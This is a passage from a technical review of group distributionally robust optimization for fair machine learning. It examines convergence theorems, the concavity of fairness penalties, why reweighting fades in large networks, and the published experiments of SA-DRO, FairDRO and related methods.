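In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) extend the ε⁻⁶ result to exponentiated weight updates. They add a second adversary that changes the records within each group. Their theorem assumes that this adversary finds the exact worst case, but their algorithm approximates it. The theorem also assumes full gradients, and losses whose values and slopes change at a limited rate.

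Every group weight must also stay above some fixed positive number. Group DRO can violate this condition because its exponentiated updates keep shrinking the weight of a group whose loss stays low. Keeping the weights within a small enough radius of the observed proportions prevents this. For the lender at r = 0.01, group B's weight cannot fall below 0.16.

The experiments use very different settings from the theorem. With ε = 0.1 and all other constants equal to 1, the theorem's model step is about 0.00000002. Konti and colleagues used a step of 0.1 for both the model and the weights, and trained for 200 rounds. The theorem therefore does not explain their results, though they may still be good evidence for the method.

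Feoktistov and colleagues analyze a method closer to how developers train networks. Their ALSO algorithm uses mini-batches and updates the model with Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. A relative-entropy penalty keeps the group weights near a chosen reference and makes the inner problem strongly concave. They prove that ALSO reaches an ε-stationary point in a number of rounds proportional to ε⁻². The batch size is also proportional to ε⁻², so the total number of per-record gradients is proportional to ε⁻⁴. The proof assumes smooth losses with bounded slopes and bounded sampling noise.

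When ζ is small, the leading term of this bound is proportional to 1/ζ⁴, so halving ζ multiplies the guaranteed number of rounds by 16. The theorem also gives a step size for the model that grows as ζ falls. This appears to be inverted, since the stated number of rounds fits a step size that shrinks with ζ⁴.

Another difference that matters for fairness is that ALSO's objective multiplies each group's weight by the group's total loss, while SA-DRO's uses the average loss. Equal weights in ALSO therefore correspond to plain training. With an 80/20 split, the adversary starts by moving weight toward the minority only if the minority's average loss is more than four times the majority's, as in SA-DRO's printed pseudocode. A developer could fix this by dividing each group's loss by its share of the data, and the proof should still work with different constants.

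Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, drop the requirement of concavity. They instead assume an extended Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which for the group weights takes the form

remaining slope ≥ μ × (shortfall)^κ

for some μ > 0 and an exponent κ between 0 and 1. The slope counts only directions in which the weights may still move. The condition rules out places where the adversary has no way to climb but has not reached the maximum. Every concave objective on a bounded set satisfies it with κ = 1, and every strongly concave one with κ = 1/2.

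For N training records, the number of single-record gradients is proportional to √N ε⁻⁴ at κ = 1 and to √N ε⁻² at κ = 1/2 or below. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the count at κ = 1 is about 320,000, compared with a billion for ε⁻⁶ rounds of full gradients, again ignoring constants. The two results define a stationary point somewhat differently. Khan and Xu require the slope to be small for both players at the current model and weights.

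Part of the saving comes from variance reduction. On 1,000 records, the algorithm computes one full gradient and then makes 22 updates that correct it with batches of 23 records. The algorithm also pulls the model toward a third set of parameters, which slowly follows the model. This slow copy removes the need for a tiny model step, so the model and the weights can move at similar speeds. The main theorem still requires the objective to be smooth in both the model and the weights.

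### When the fairness penalty breaks concavity

The results so far apply to SA-DRO only if the inner problem stays concave when λF is added. It does if the developer computes F on the records as collected, because F is then constant in the group weights q. But SA-DRO's pseudocode includes a term for how F changes with q, so whether the problem stays concave can depend on the choice of penalty.

As shown earlier, DDP is constant in q when there are two groups, and this holds for any number of possible predictions. With more groups, each term in DDP is the absolute difference between a group's prediction rate and the overall rate. The overall rate is linear in q, so each term is convex in q, and so is their sum.

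For three groups and two outcomes, DDP is twice the sum of two quantities: the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates, and the distance between the overall rate and the middle group's rate. The adversary can increase the second quantity by moving the overall rate either up or down, so it may climb toward a local maximum that is not the global one.

Suppose three equally large groups have approval rates of 30%, 51% and 70% and losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, λ is 0.9, and the radius is 0.25. The overall approval rate starts at 50.3%, just below the middle group's rate, so the adversary's gradient ascent pushes it down. The ascent ends at weights of about (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), which reduces the weight of the group with the highest loss. The objective there is 1.093, and any small change in the weights would lower it, but the true maximum is 1.109, at weights of about (0.13, 0.32,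 0.54).

This also breaks the condition that Khan and Xu assume, because the slope is zero even though the shortfall is 0.016. Their theorem for smooth functions would not apply anyway, because DDP has a corner where the overall rate equals the middle group's rate.

Mutual information has no such problem. It equals the entropy of the overall prediction rates minus the weighted average of the groups' entropies:

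I(q) = H(Σ q_s a_s) − Σ q_s H(a_s)

where a_s is the set of prediction rates in group s, and entropy H measures how spread out the rates are. Entropy is concave, the overall rates are linear in q, and the second term is linear. Mutual information is therefore concave in q for any number of groups.

ERMI, the chi-squared measure of dependence, is concave in q when there are two groups. If their approval rates are a and b and the overall rate is c, approvals contribute a + b − ab/c to ERMI, apart from a constant. This is concave in q because c is linear in q and 1/c is convex in c, and the same argument works for refusals. With three groups, concavity can fail, for example at approval rates of 0%, 10% and 20%.

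| Penalty on the reweighted population | Two groups | Three or more groups |
|---|---|---|
| DDP | Constant in q | Convex in q, so the inner problem may not be concave |
| Mutual information | Concave in q | Concave in q |
| ERMI | Concave in q | Not always concave in q |

The main SA-DRO experiments use two groups, so this problem does not affect them. With more groups, a developer can use mutual information or compute the penalty on the records as collected.

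The proofs also restrict how the penalty can depend on θ. The duality-gap guarantee requires F to be convex in θ, and approval rates generally aren't, even in a logistic regression. A penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores would be convex in a linear model, but it would not guarantee equal approval rates. The results for neural networks do not require convexity, but most assume smoothness. The absolute difference in approval rates is not smooth at zero, the value the penalty pushes it toward. Squaring the difference fixes this but makes the push much weaker when the rates are nearly equal.

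### Swinging weights and fitted curves

FairDRO's weights oscillated much like those in the one-number example until Jung and colleagues smoothed them with a shrinking step. After 70 epochs on their schedule, the final weights are an average of past best responses, and the last 20 epochs contribute about 96% of that average. The averaging theorem for convex losses suggests this should help, but the theorem is about averaging both the models and the weights, and FairDRO averages only the weights.

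The convex theory doesn't cover FairDRO for two other reasons. Its weights can be negative, and a negative weight turns a convex loss into a concave one. Its learner and adversary also use different losses, so their regrets no longer add up to the duality gap of a single game. Steady weights are therefore weak evidence of convergence.

In *FAST-CAD*, Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025) claim that their algorithm for training a neural network converges with high probability at a rate of √(log m / T), where m is the number of groups. The algorithm combines group DRO with a penalty that makes it hard to predict a patient's group from the network's internal features. The network diagnoses strokes from video and audio, and they trained it on 2,430 simulated patients in 12 groups defined by age, sex and posture. They also fit a 1/√T curve to the worst-group loss.

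FAST-CAD's stated rate does not contradict the lower bound of Soma and colleagues, because T counts rounds in the rate and records in the bound. FAST-CAD's weight update needs every group's loss in each round, so T rounds use at least mT records. Measured in records, the rate is no better than √(m log m / records), which is similar to GDRO-EXP3's.

The larger problem is that Sha and colleagues justify the rate by comparison with online convex optimisation, but their network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The convergence proof needs bounds on both the adversary's regret and the learner's. The adversary's regret can still shrink at that rate, because the weighted loss is linear in q for any model, but the learner's regret has no such bound.

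A good fit to 1/√T does not show that training is approaching the best achievable loss. If the worst-group loss follows 0.30 + 0.5/√T exactly and the best achievable value is 0.10, the fit is perfect, but training is converging to a loss three times as high as necessary. The theorem limits the distance from the best value, which cannot be read from a loss curve. A curve from one training run also does not test how the result depends on T, because FAST-CAD sets its weight step from the planned number of rounds. Testing the rate would require separate runs of different lengths and a known minimum, as in the experiments of Soma and colleagues with linear models.

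## Reweighting in large networks and with small groups

A large network can fit every training example, even in the smallest group. All the group losses are then close to zero, so changing the group weights has almost no effect, as with the lender's perfect classifier. The network may still make far more mistakes on new people from one group than from another.

A parity penalty can keep the losses from vanishing. If the groups' repayment rates differ, as in the lender's data, a strong enough penalty forces the network to misclassify some training records, so the group weights still matter. But a large network could reduce the penalty by memorising which of B's defaulters to approve, and the equal approval rates might not hold for new applicants.

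### Why fixed weights can stop mattering

Logistic loss, the two-outcome form of cross-entropy, never quite reaches zero. For one record it is log(1 + e^(−u)), where the margin u is positive if the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. For large margins the loss is close to e^(−u), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. If the data are separable, meaning that some classifier of the chosen type gets every training label right, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by raising all the margins without limit, and the fixed amount log w becomes negligible in comparison.

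For example, take two past applicants, a defaulter at x = −1 and a repayer at x = 1. The model's score is θx + b, and the lender approves anyone with a positive score. Without weights, the boundary between approval and refusal is at x = 0. If the defaulter has a weight of 10 and training starts from zero, b settles near −½ log 10 while θ keeps growing. The boundary is then at about

x = log 10 / (2θ)

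With a step size of 0.1, it is 0.23 after about 250 steps, 0.12 after about 35,000 and 0.06 after about 770 million. The weight has no effect in the limit, but training approaches the limit extremely slowly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result for linear classifiers. Gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training records. For almost all datasets, the gap between the learned boundary and the maximum-margin boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. Other training methods, such as Adam, can lead to a different boundary.

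*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the analysis to weighted losses. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason why the weights don't affect the final boundary. Giving a record a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copying a record doesn't change which boundary is furthest from the record nearest to it.

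The effect of weighting also fades in real networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights had a significant effect early in training. After enough epochs, the results were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. For the lender, a radius of 0.25 allows a weight ratio of only 2.7:1 between a loan in B and a loan in A.

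### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, with groups that combine the label with another attribute. The task in Waterbirds is to tell whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA is the hair-colour task described earlier. The task in MultiNLI is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other attribute is whether negation words are present. The table shows accuracy on new data for the worst group.

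| Training settings | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Plain training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Plain training | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Plain training | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

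With standard settings, both methods fit at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The adversary made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 16.9 points better, even though both networks fit all the training images. The Waterbirds result contradicts Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that the adversary brought no improvement at these settings.

Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy in most cases. It stops the network from fitting all the training data, so the network fits some groups less well than others, and the weights influence which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the worst group's training accuracy was 35.7% with plain training and 97.5% with group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. The right kind of regularisation depends on the network, since a stronger penalty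 did not help the language model used for MultiNLI.

These gains come from an adversary that can move the group weights any distance from the observed proportions. If the weights had to stay within a radius of 0.5625 of those proportions, the smallest Waterbirds group could reach only about 9% of the total weight, so the gains might be much smaller.

### A theorem about reweighting in general

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study the class of algorithms that give each training record a fixed or changing weight and train on the weighted loss. This class includes SA-DRO without its fairness penalty.

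Their simplest theorem covers linear models with squared loss and more parameters than records. The gradient for one record is a multiple of that record's features. Weights change the gradient's size but not its direction, so training can only add linear combinations of the records' features to the starting parameters. If no record's features are a linear combination of the others', training can reach exactly one model that fits all the labels. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore produces the same model as unweighted training.

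In very wide networks trained with squared loss, reweighting gives almost the same final predictions as plain training, and the difference shrinks as the width grows. This theorem requires the weights to converge to positive values. A small radius helps meet this condition, since any radius below 0.25 keeps both of the lender's group weights positive. Reweighting can therefore still have little effect when the adversary is limited to a small radius.

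Even with a weak penalty on the parameters, reweighting gives nearly the same predictions as plain training. If the training loss stays below ε, the two sets of predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits. Plain training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same model with a penalty strength of 0.1, but different models with a strength of 10.

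The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper is broader than its theorems. The result for logistic loss without regularisation covers only linear models, because the proof for wide networks needs the parameters to stay near their starting values, and logistic loss makes them grow without limit. All the theorems assume very long training. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but cite benchmarks based on real applications where reweighting still did not clearly beat plain training. The theorems also do not apply to SA-DRO when its parity penalty is strong enough to keep the training loss above zero.

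### Keeping the weights effective

In the example with two applicants, regularisation works by limiting θ. The boundary stays at 0.23 if the penalty holds θ at 5, and at 0.12 if it holds θ at 10. The effect of a given set of weights thus depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty, a consequence Byrd and Lipton call "perplexing". A developer who trains a large network with SA-DRO would have to tune the radius and the regularisation together. Byrd and Lipton found no such benefit from dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training.

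Wang and colleagues argue that the cause is the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls like 1/u when the margin u is large. With this loss, the ratio of the two margins in the same example approaches the cube root of the weight, and the boundary settles at 0.37 instead of returning to 0.

The cube root means the weights may have to be very large. Wang and colleagues study data with two labels, where one label has τ times as many records as the other. For a linear model in very high dimensions, they prove a bound on the test error when each minority record has a weight of about τ³, instead of the usual τ. If the same rule applied to the lender's 80/20 split, group B would need 94% of the total weight, which would require a radius of 3.4, compared with 0.5625 for equal weights. In tests on neural networks, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy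 by up to 9 percentage points.

In *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*, Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024) propose a bi-level method in which the learner trains on one part of the data. After each epoch, the adversary updates the group weights using error rates on the other part. Those error rates can stay well above zero even if the network fits its training data perfectly.

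They also propose a tempered loss, which divides the margin of each correctly classified record by its group's weight. For a linear classifier on separable data, this makes the minimum margin in each group proportional to the group's weight. The table gives the worst group's error rate on new data, averaged over five splits.

| Dataset | Plain training | Group DRO | Bi-level | Bi-level with tempered loss |
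|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8% | 33.2% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 29.0% | 25.5% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Adult | 44.1% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 16.1% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| German Credit | 100.0% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 63.8% |

Using separate data halved the error on Waterbirds but lowered it by only 1 point on Adult, which is less than the variation between splits. Ordinary group DRO had already cut the error on Adult by almost half, perhaps because the network did not fit that dataset perfectly. German Credit has only 1,000 people in eight groups, and its group DRO results varied by more than 20 points between splits.

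Martinez Gil and colleagues also tested a limited adversary, which must leave each group at least a set fraction of its observed proportion. For the lender, a fraction of one half would let B's weight range from 0.1 to 0.6, so the limit acts much like a ball. They scored this version by the mean of the average error and the worst group's error. On Waterbirds, the bi-level method scored 17.1%, plain training 18.2% and ordinary group DRO 18.7%. On Adult, the bi-level method scored 23.8%, slightly worse than ordinary group DRO at 22.0%. Separate data therefore helped much less with a limited adversary, though this is partly because the average error makes up half of the score.

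The tempered loss would have to change to work with a ball around the observed proportions. It uses the group weight, so at weights of (0.6, 0.4) the lender's group B would get a smaller margin than A, even though the adversary had doubled B's weight. Replacing the weight with the ratio q_s / p_s, rescaled to at most 1, would give B the larger margin.

Thudi and Maddison's *MixMax* (2025) addresses a difficulty group DRO has with neural networks that is separate from overfitting, the non-convexity of the loss. It does this by formulating the problem in terms of prediction functions instead of network parameters.

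### Sampling error in small groups

Measuring error rates on separate data removes the bias from overfitting, but the estimates for small groups are still noisy. In a group of 50 people with a true error rate of 20%, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. Two groups with the same true error rate can by chance have measured rates that differ by several points, and the adversary will then add weight to the group with the higher measured rate.

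A smaller radius reduces how much sampling noise inflates the measured worst-case error. If the lender holds back 200 loans from A and 50 from B, and both groups have a true error rate of 20%, the measured worst-case error exceeds that rate by an average of 0.2 points at r = 0.01, 1.0 point at r = 0.25 and 2.5 points at r = 4. The radius makes more difference when there are more groups. If ten groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will be about 29%, and group DRO will move all the weight to that group. A radius of 0.25 reduces the excess from about 9 points to about 2.6. But a small radius also weakens the response to real differences in error between groups.

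More training does not remove this noise if the adversary uses the same 50 people in every epoch. Martinez Gil and colleagues prove a bound for the easier case in which the adversary gets a new sample each round. With two groups of at least 50 people each, the true worst-case error exceeds the measured one by at most 19 points, with 95% probability. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 740 people in the smaller group.

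If the adversary uses training losses instead, overfitting can make it give small groups too little weight. In Sagawa and colleagues' strongly regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore added C/√n_s to each group's loss, where n_s is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.9 points. If C is too large, the adjustment helps the small groups but harms the large ones. SA-DRO could use the same adjustment within its ball.

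Noise also makes it hard to compute a confidence interval for the result. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a variant of group DRO for data from several sources, such as hospitals. They show that the estimated model may not follow a normal distribution when the sources are very similar or when one source gets nearly all the weight. The standard bootstrap can fail in these cases, so they construct intervals by repeatedly and randomly perturbing the problem.

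### Allowing for uncertainty inside each group

Two methods from 2025 add a second adversary that changes the records within each group. In one, Konti and colleagues penalize this adversary for changing a record's features, and compute each group's loss on the altered records. They tested the method on the Adult dataset with six groups defined by race and income, after changing the mix of education levels in the training data. The worst group's accuracy was 8.2% with plain training, 56.1% with group DRO and 61.3% with their method.

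The gain over group DRO is uncertain because the results varied by 3.9 and 6.1 points across ten runs, and Konti and colleagues chose the best of several penalty strengths for their own method. The penalty for moving weights away from the observed proportions is also equally strong for every group, so the method does not account for the greater sampling error in smaller groups.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) does take group size into account. Its second adversary can move the network's internal representation of a record by at most ε/√n_s, where ε is a constant the developer chooses. The limit is therefore four times as large for a group of 50 as for a group of 800.

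The method was tested on the standard datasets and on versions where the smallest group changes between training and testing. In the altered CelebA, for example, blond men wear no glasses in the training images but all wear them in the test images. CMNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits. The table shows the worst group's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues' method |
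|---|---|---|
| CMNIST, standard | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| CMNIST, altered | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, standard | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, altered | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, standard | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, altered | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The standard datasets are the better test of sampling error because their groups were not deliberately changed, and the method gained at most 1.1 points on them. It is much more useful when the people in a small group differ from those in the training data.

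Neither method stops the group adversary from reacting to noise. Altering records in the worst direction raises a group's measured loss. In Jo and colleagues' method, this increase tends to be largest for small groups, so the adversary gives them more weight. A radius on the group weights could limit that effect. Jo and colleagues include such a radius in their general formula but set it to infinity in the method they tested.

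## The authors' own experiments on accuracy and fairness

Lei and colleagues presented SA-DRO at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their experiments test whether a parity penalty shifts both groups toward the majority's prediction rate, and whether the adversary reduces this shift. The experiments on FairDRO instead measure differences in accuracy between groups.

### SA-DRO on COMPAS and Adult

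In the COMPAS test, a classifier uses 12 features to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and the groups are white and non-white defendants. In the Adult test, it uses 64 features to predict high income, and the groups are men and women. Lei and colleagues drew samples in which one group made up 80% of both the training and the test data. This group was non-white defendants in COMPAS (2,500 records for training and 750 for testing) and men in Adult (15,000 and 5,000).

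They first trained with a parity penalty alone and raised its strength λ from 0 to 1. DDP fell sharply, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and the groups' prediction rates moved toward the majority's. They then fixed λ at 0.9 and added the adversary, with a penalty of ζ = 0.9 per unit of divergence, to two existing methods. KDE, by Cho, Hwang and Suh, smooths prediction rates, and RFI (Rényi fair inference) penalises maximal correlation. The table's layout pairs KDE with a neural network and RFI with logistic regression.

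The negative rate is the share of a group that the classifier predicts will not reoffend, or will have a low income.

| Data and method | Accuracy | DDP | Majority's negative rate | Minority's negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, plain network | 68.0% | 0.287 | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, KDE | 66.8% | 0.027 | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, KDE with SA-DRO | 66.0% | 0.009 | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| COMPAS, plain logistic regression | 67.5% | 0.287 | 47.0% | 74.5% |
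| COMPAS, RFI | 66.4% | 0.021 | 48.1% | 50.2% |
| COMPAS, RFI with SA-DRO | 65.4% | 0.017 | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adult, plain network | 85.1% | 0.183 | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Adult, KDE | 83.2% | 0.023 | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Adult, KDE with SA-DRO | 82.5% | 0.012 | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Adult, plain logistic regression | 82.0% | 0.189 | 67.5% | 88.1% |
| Adult, RFI | 80.6% | 0.019 | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Adult, RFI with SA-DRO | 80.1% | 0.021 | 76.2% | 78.3% |

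KDE alone barely changes the predictions for non-white defendants, but it doubles the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend, from 25.3% to 51.0%. With the adversary, the classifier predicts that 38.4% of non-white and 37.5% of white defendants will reoffend. The adversary lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points in the four comparisons.

DDP falls in three of the four comparisons and rises slightly for RFI on Adult, from 0.019 to 0.021. None of these changes means much. The COMPAS test set has only 150 white defendants, so even a classifier with exact parity would typically show a gap of about 3.5 points. That is larger than the gap in any of the four COMPAS results with a penalty. The small differences in accuracy are just as uncertain, since 0.8 points on COMPAS is six defendants.

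The printed rates are probably averages over several runs, because a single test of 150 people cannot give a rate of 49.0% (73 people would be 48.7% and 74 would be 49.3%). Averaging would reduce the noise, but Lei and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. Averaging could also hide unfairness. The printed DDP equals the difference between the two printed rates in every row except those for plain logistic regression, so a 4-point gap in one run may have cancelled an opposite 4-point gap in another.

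### How close the rates come to the midpoint

In the simple model with two groups and exact parity, a strong enough adversary moves the common rate to the midpoint of the groups' original rates. The published results closely match this prediction. The last two columns show averages of the two groups' negative rates.

| Data and method | Midpoint of the plain-training rates | Penalty alone | With SA-DRO |
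|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, KDE | 60.4% | 47.7% | 62.1% |
| COMPAS, RFI | 60.8% | 49.2% | 60.2% |
| Adult, KDE | 83.2% | 76.2% | 84.0% |
| Adult, RFI | 77.8% | 68.9% | 77.3% |

All four SA-DRO results are within 2 points of the midpoint between the majority's and the minority's plain-training rates. On a scale from 0 at the majority's rate to 100 at the minority's, SA-DRO's results fall between 47 and 56, while those from the penalty alone fall between 6 and 12. Chance could explain one such SA-DRO result but is unlikely to explain all four.

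The match is with the rates that plain training predicts, but Theorem 1 is about the rates in the labels, which can be very different. According to counts from Jung and colleagues, 51% of non-white and 61% of white defendants in COMPAS did not reoffend. If the resampled data have similar rates, the plain network widened a 10-point difference to 29 points, and KDE's rates ended up closer to the network's 46% for the majority than to the 51% in the labels. This can happen because COMPAS is far from meeting the theorem's assumption that the features determine the label, as the accuracy of 68% shows.

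### A price that should barely move the weights

The size of the adversary's effect is hard to explain. If the minority's cross-entropy is 0.1 higher than the majority's, the formula derived earlier gives the minority a weight of only 0.209 at ζ = 0.9, up from 0.2. At the same gap, ζ would have to be about 0.027, more than 30 times smaller, to produce the equal weights that the simple model associates with the midpoint.

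The fairness penalty can't make up the difference. KDE penalises DDP, which does not depend on the group weights when there are two groups. RFI's penalty does depend on them, but the prediction rates are so close at the end of training that it would raise the minority's weight by only about 0.002.

The coefficient in the code may act as a radius, which limits how far the weights can move from the observed proportions, instead of as a penalty on that movement. A radius of 0.9 would let the minority's weight reach 0.58, more than enough for the midpoint. Lei and colleagues also varied the coefficient from 0 to 1 and write that the prediction rates shift from the majority's toward the midpoint, but they do not say which end of the range gives which result. However, according to the figure caption in their earlier version, the weights return to the original proportions as the coefficient rises,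 which fits a penalty better than a radius.

Another possibility is the difference in scale suggested earlier, but the code would have to multiply the average losses by about 30 or more, or divide the divergence by a similar factor.

A weaker adversary than the simple model suggests may also be enough to move the common rate. In that model, moving the rate by 15 points would lower accuracy by 9 points, but on COMPAS the same move lowered it by only 0.8. Many common rates are therefore almost equally good, and a small change to the objective could move the solution a long way. In fact, the SA-DRO classifier has a lower total of error rate plus 0.9 times DDP on COMPAS than KDE alone (34.8 points against 35.6), even though this objective leaves out the adversary. With an objective this flat, random differences between training runs could also move the common rate, but they would not explain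 why it ended up near the midpoint all four times.

The final group weights would show which explanation is right, but Lei and colleagues do not report them. The experiments are good evidence that their program moves prediction rates to the midpoint, but weak evidence that a divergence limit of known size is the cause.

### Hair colour as the sensitive group

The third dataset, CelebA, shows how far a parity penalty can distort predictions. The classifier predicts a person's sex from a photograph, and the groups are people with and without blond hair. Lei and colleagues made blond people 80% of the 5,000 training and 2,000 test images. In the images that Jung and colleagues counted, only 22% of people are blond, and 94% of those blond people are women.

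Parity then requires the classifier to classify the same share of non-blond and blond people as women. With a penalty on mutual information, the share of non-blond people it classified as women apparently rose from 57.3% to 98.8%. Lei and colleagues write that overall accuracy stayed almost the same, but this is hard to reconcile with a change that affects at least 166 of the 400 non-blond people in the test set. If the classifier misclassified no more than a tenth of them under plain training, overall accuracy must have fallen by at least 4 percentage points.

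The example clearly shows the pull toward the majority's rate, but it has little value as a test of fairness, because nobody has a reason to want equal numbers of women among blond and non-blond people. Lei and colleagues did not publish SA-DRO results for this version of the task.

### Clients with different majorities

Lei and colleagues tested the adversary in a federated setting, where the pull toward the majority does the most harm. They divided the Adult dataset among four clients, each with 3,000 training and 750 test records. They describe client 1 as 80% women and the other three as 20% women, so the largest group at client 1 is a minority in the network. FedAvg, the standard federated method, trains one model for all clients by averaging their updates. FedKDE and FedFACL add parity penalties to FedAvg. FACL is another existing penalty on dependence.

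| Method | Accuracy, client 1 | DDP, client 1 | Accuracy, other clients | DDP, other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no penalty | 82.5% | 0.208 | 90.3% | 0.206 |
| FedKDE | 74.8% | 0.022 | 89.9% | 0.029 |
| FedKDE with SA-DRO | 79.3% | 0.041 | 89.6% | 0.042 |
| KDE, each client alone | 79.0% | 0.032 | 88.2% | 0.014 |
| FedFACL | 74.5% | 0.014 | 89.7% | 0.031 |
| FedFACL with SA-DRO | 79.0% | 0.049 | 89.1% | 0.036 |
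| FACL, each client alone | 79.1% | 0.025 | 88.6% | 0.017 |

The parity penalty lowers accuracy by almost 8 points at client 1 and by less than 1 point at the other clients. SA-DRO restores 4.5 points at client 1, but DDP there rises from 0.022 to 0.041 with KDE and from 0.014 to 0.049 with FACL. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from weaker parity. But if accuracy rose with DDP at the average rate seen in client 1's own model, the increase in DDP with KDE would account for only about 0.3 points, so most of the gain must come from something else.

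Lei and colleagues argue that client 1 has little incentive to join the network if its own fair model is better than the shared one, and that SA-DRO solves this by giving client 1 higher accuracy than it could reach alone. The gain with KDE is 0.3 points, about two people in the test set, and with FACL client 1 does slightly worse. In both cases its DDP is higher than with its own model. SA-DRO removes most of client 1's incentive to leave the network, but these results don't show an incentive to join.

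The accuracies also suggest that the description of the clients swaps the sexes. By Jung and colleagues' counts, always predicting a low income would be right about 85% of the time at a client with 80% women, and 73% of the time at a client with 80% men. At client 1, plain FedAvg reached only 82.5%, and a model trained by that client alone reached 81.6%. These results make much more sense if client 1 has mostly men and the others have mostly women. FedKDE would then predict low incomes for most of the men at client 1, and its accuracy of 74.8% would be close to the 73% from always predicting a low income. A client whose majority differs from the network's would still bear most of the loss in accuracy, but that client would be the one with mostly men.

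SA-DRO helps less in the federated version of CelebA, which has five clients. With KDE, it raises client 1's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.0% and lowers its DDP from 0.088 to 0.063. With FACL, it raises accuracy from 67.0% to 68.5%. Client 1 would reach 69.7% with its own fair KDE model and 69.1% with its own fair FACL model, while FedAvg without a fairness penalty gives it 94.8%. SA-DRO therefore recovers only a small part of the accuracy that client 1 loses when parity is enforced.

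### FairDRO on five datasets

Jung and colleagues compared FairDRO with plain training and nine other methods. They used logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS, image networks on UTKFace and CelebA, and a language model on CivilComments. UTKFace has more than 20,000 face photographs, with three age classes to predict and four ethnic groups. The CivilComments task is to identify toxic comments, grouped by which of five ethnic categories they mention.

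They measured unfairness with DCA, which compares the groups' accuracy within each true label, and accuracy with balanced accuracy, which counts every combination of group and label equally. They trained all methods with a balanced loss. The table gives averages over four random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows the competing method with the lowest DCA.

| Dataset | Plain accuracy | Plain DCA | FairDRO accuracy | FairDRO DCA | Best rival's DCA |
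|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.0% | 6.8 | 79.2% | 2.0 (0.4) | 2.6 (0.4), PL |
| COMPAS | 63.3% | 14.5 | 62.0% | 5.2 (0.9) | 6.0 (1.1), LBC |
| UTKFace | 78.8% | 19.4 | 79.5% | 14.3 (1.3) | 15.9 (2.5), FairBatch |
| CivilComments | 78.1% | 12.2 | 77.7% | 7.1 (1.4) | 7.0 (1.0), LBC |
| CelebA | 85.8% | 14.2 | 88.0% | 2.6 (0.8) | 1.5 (0.8), PL |

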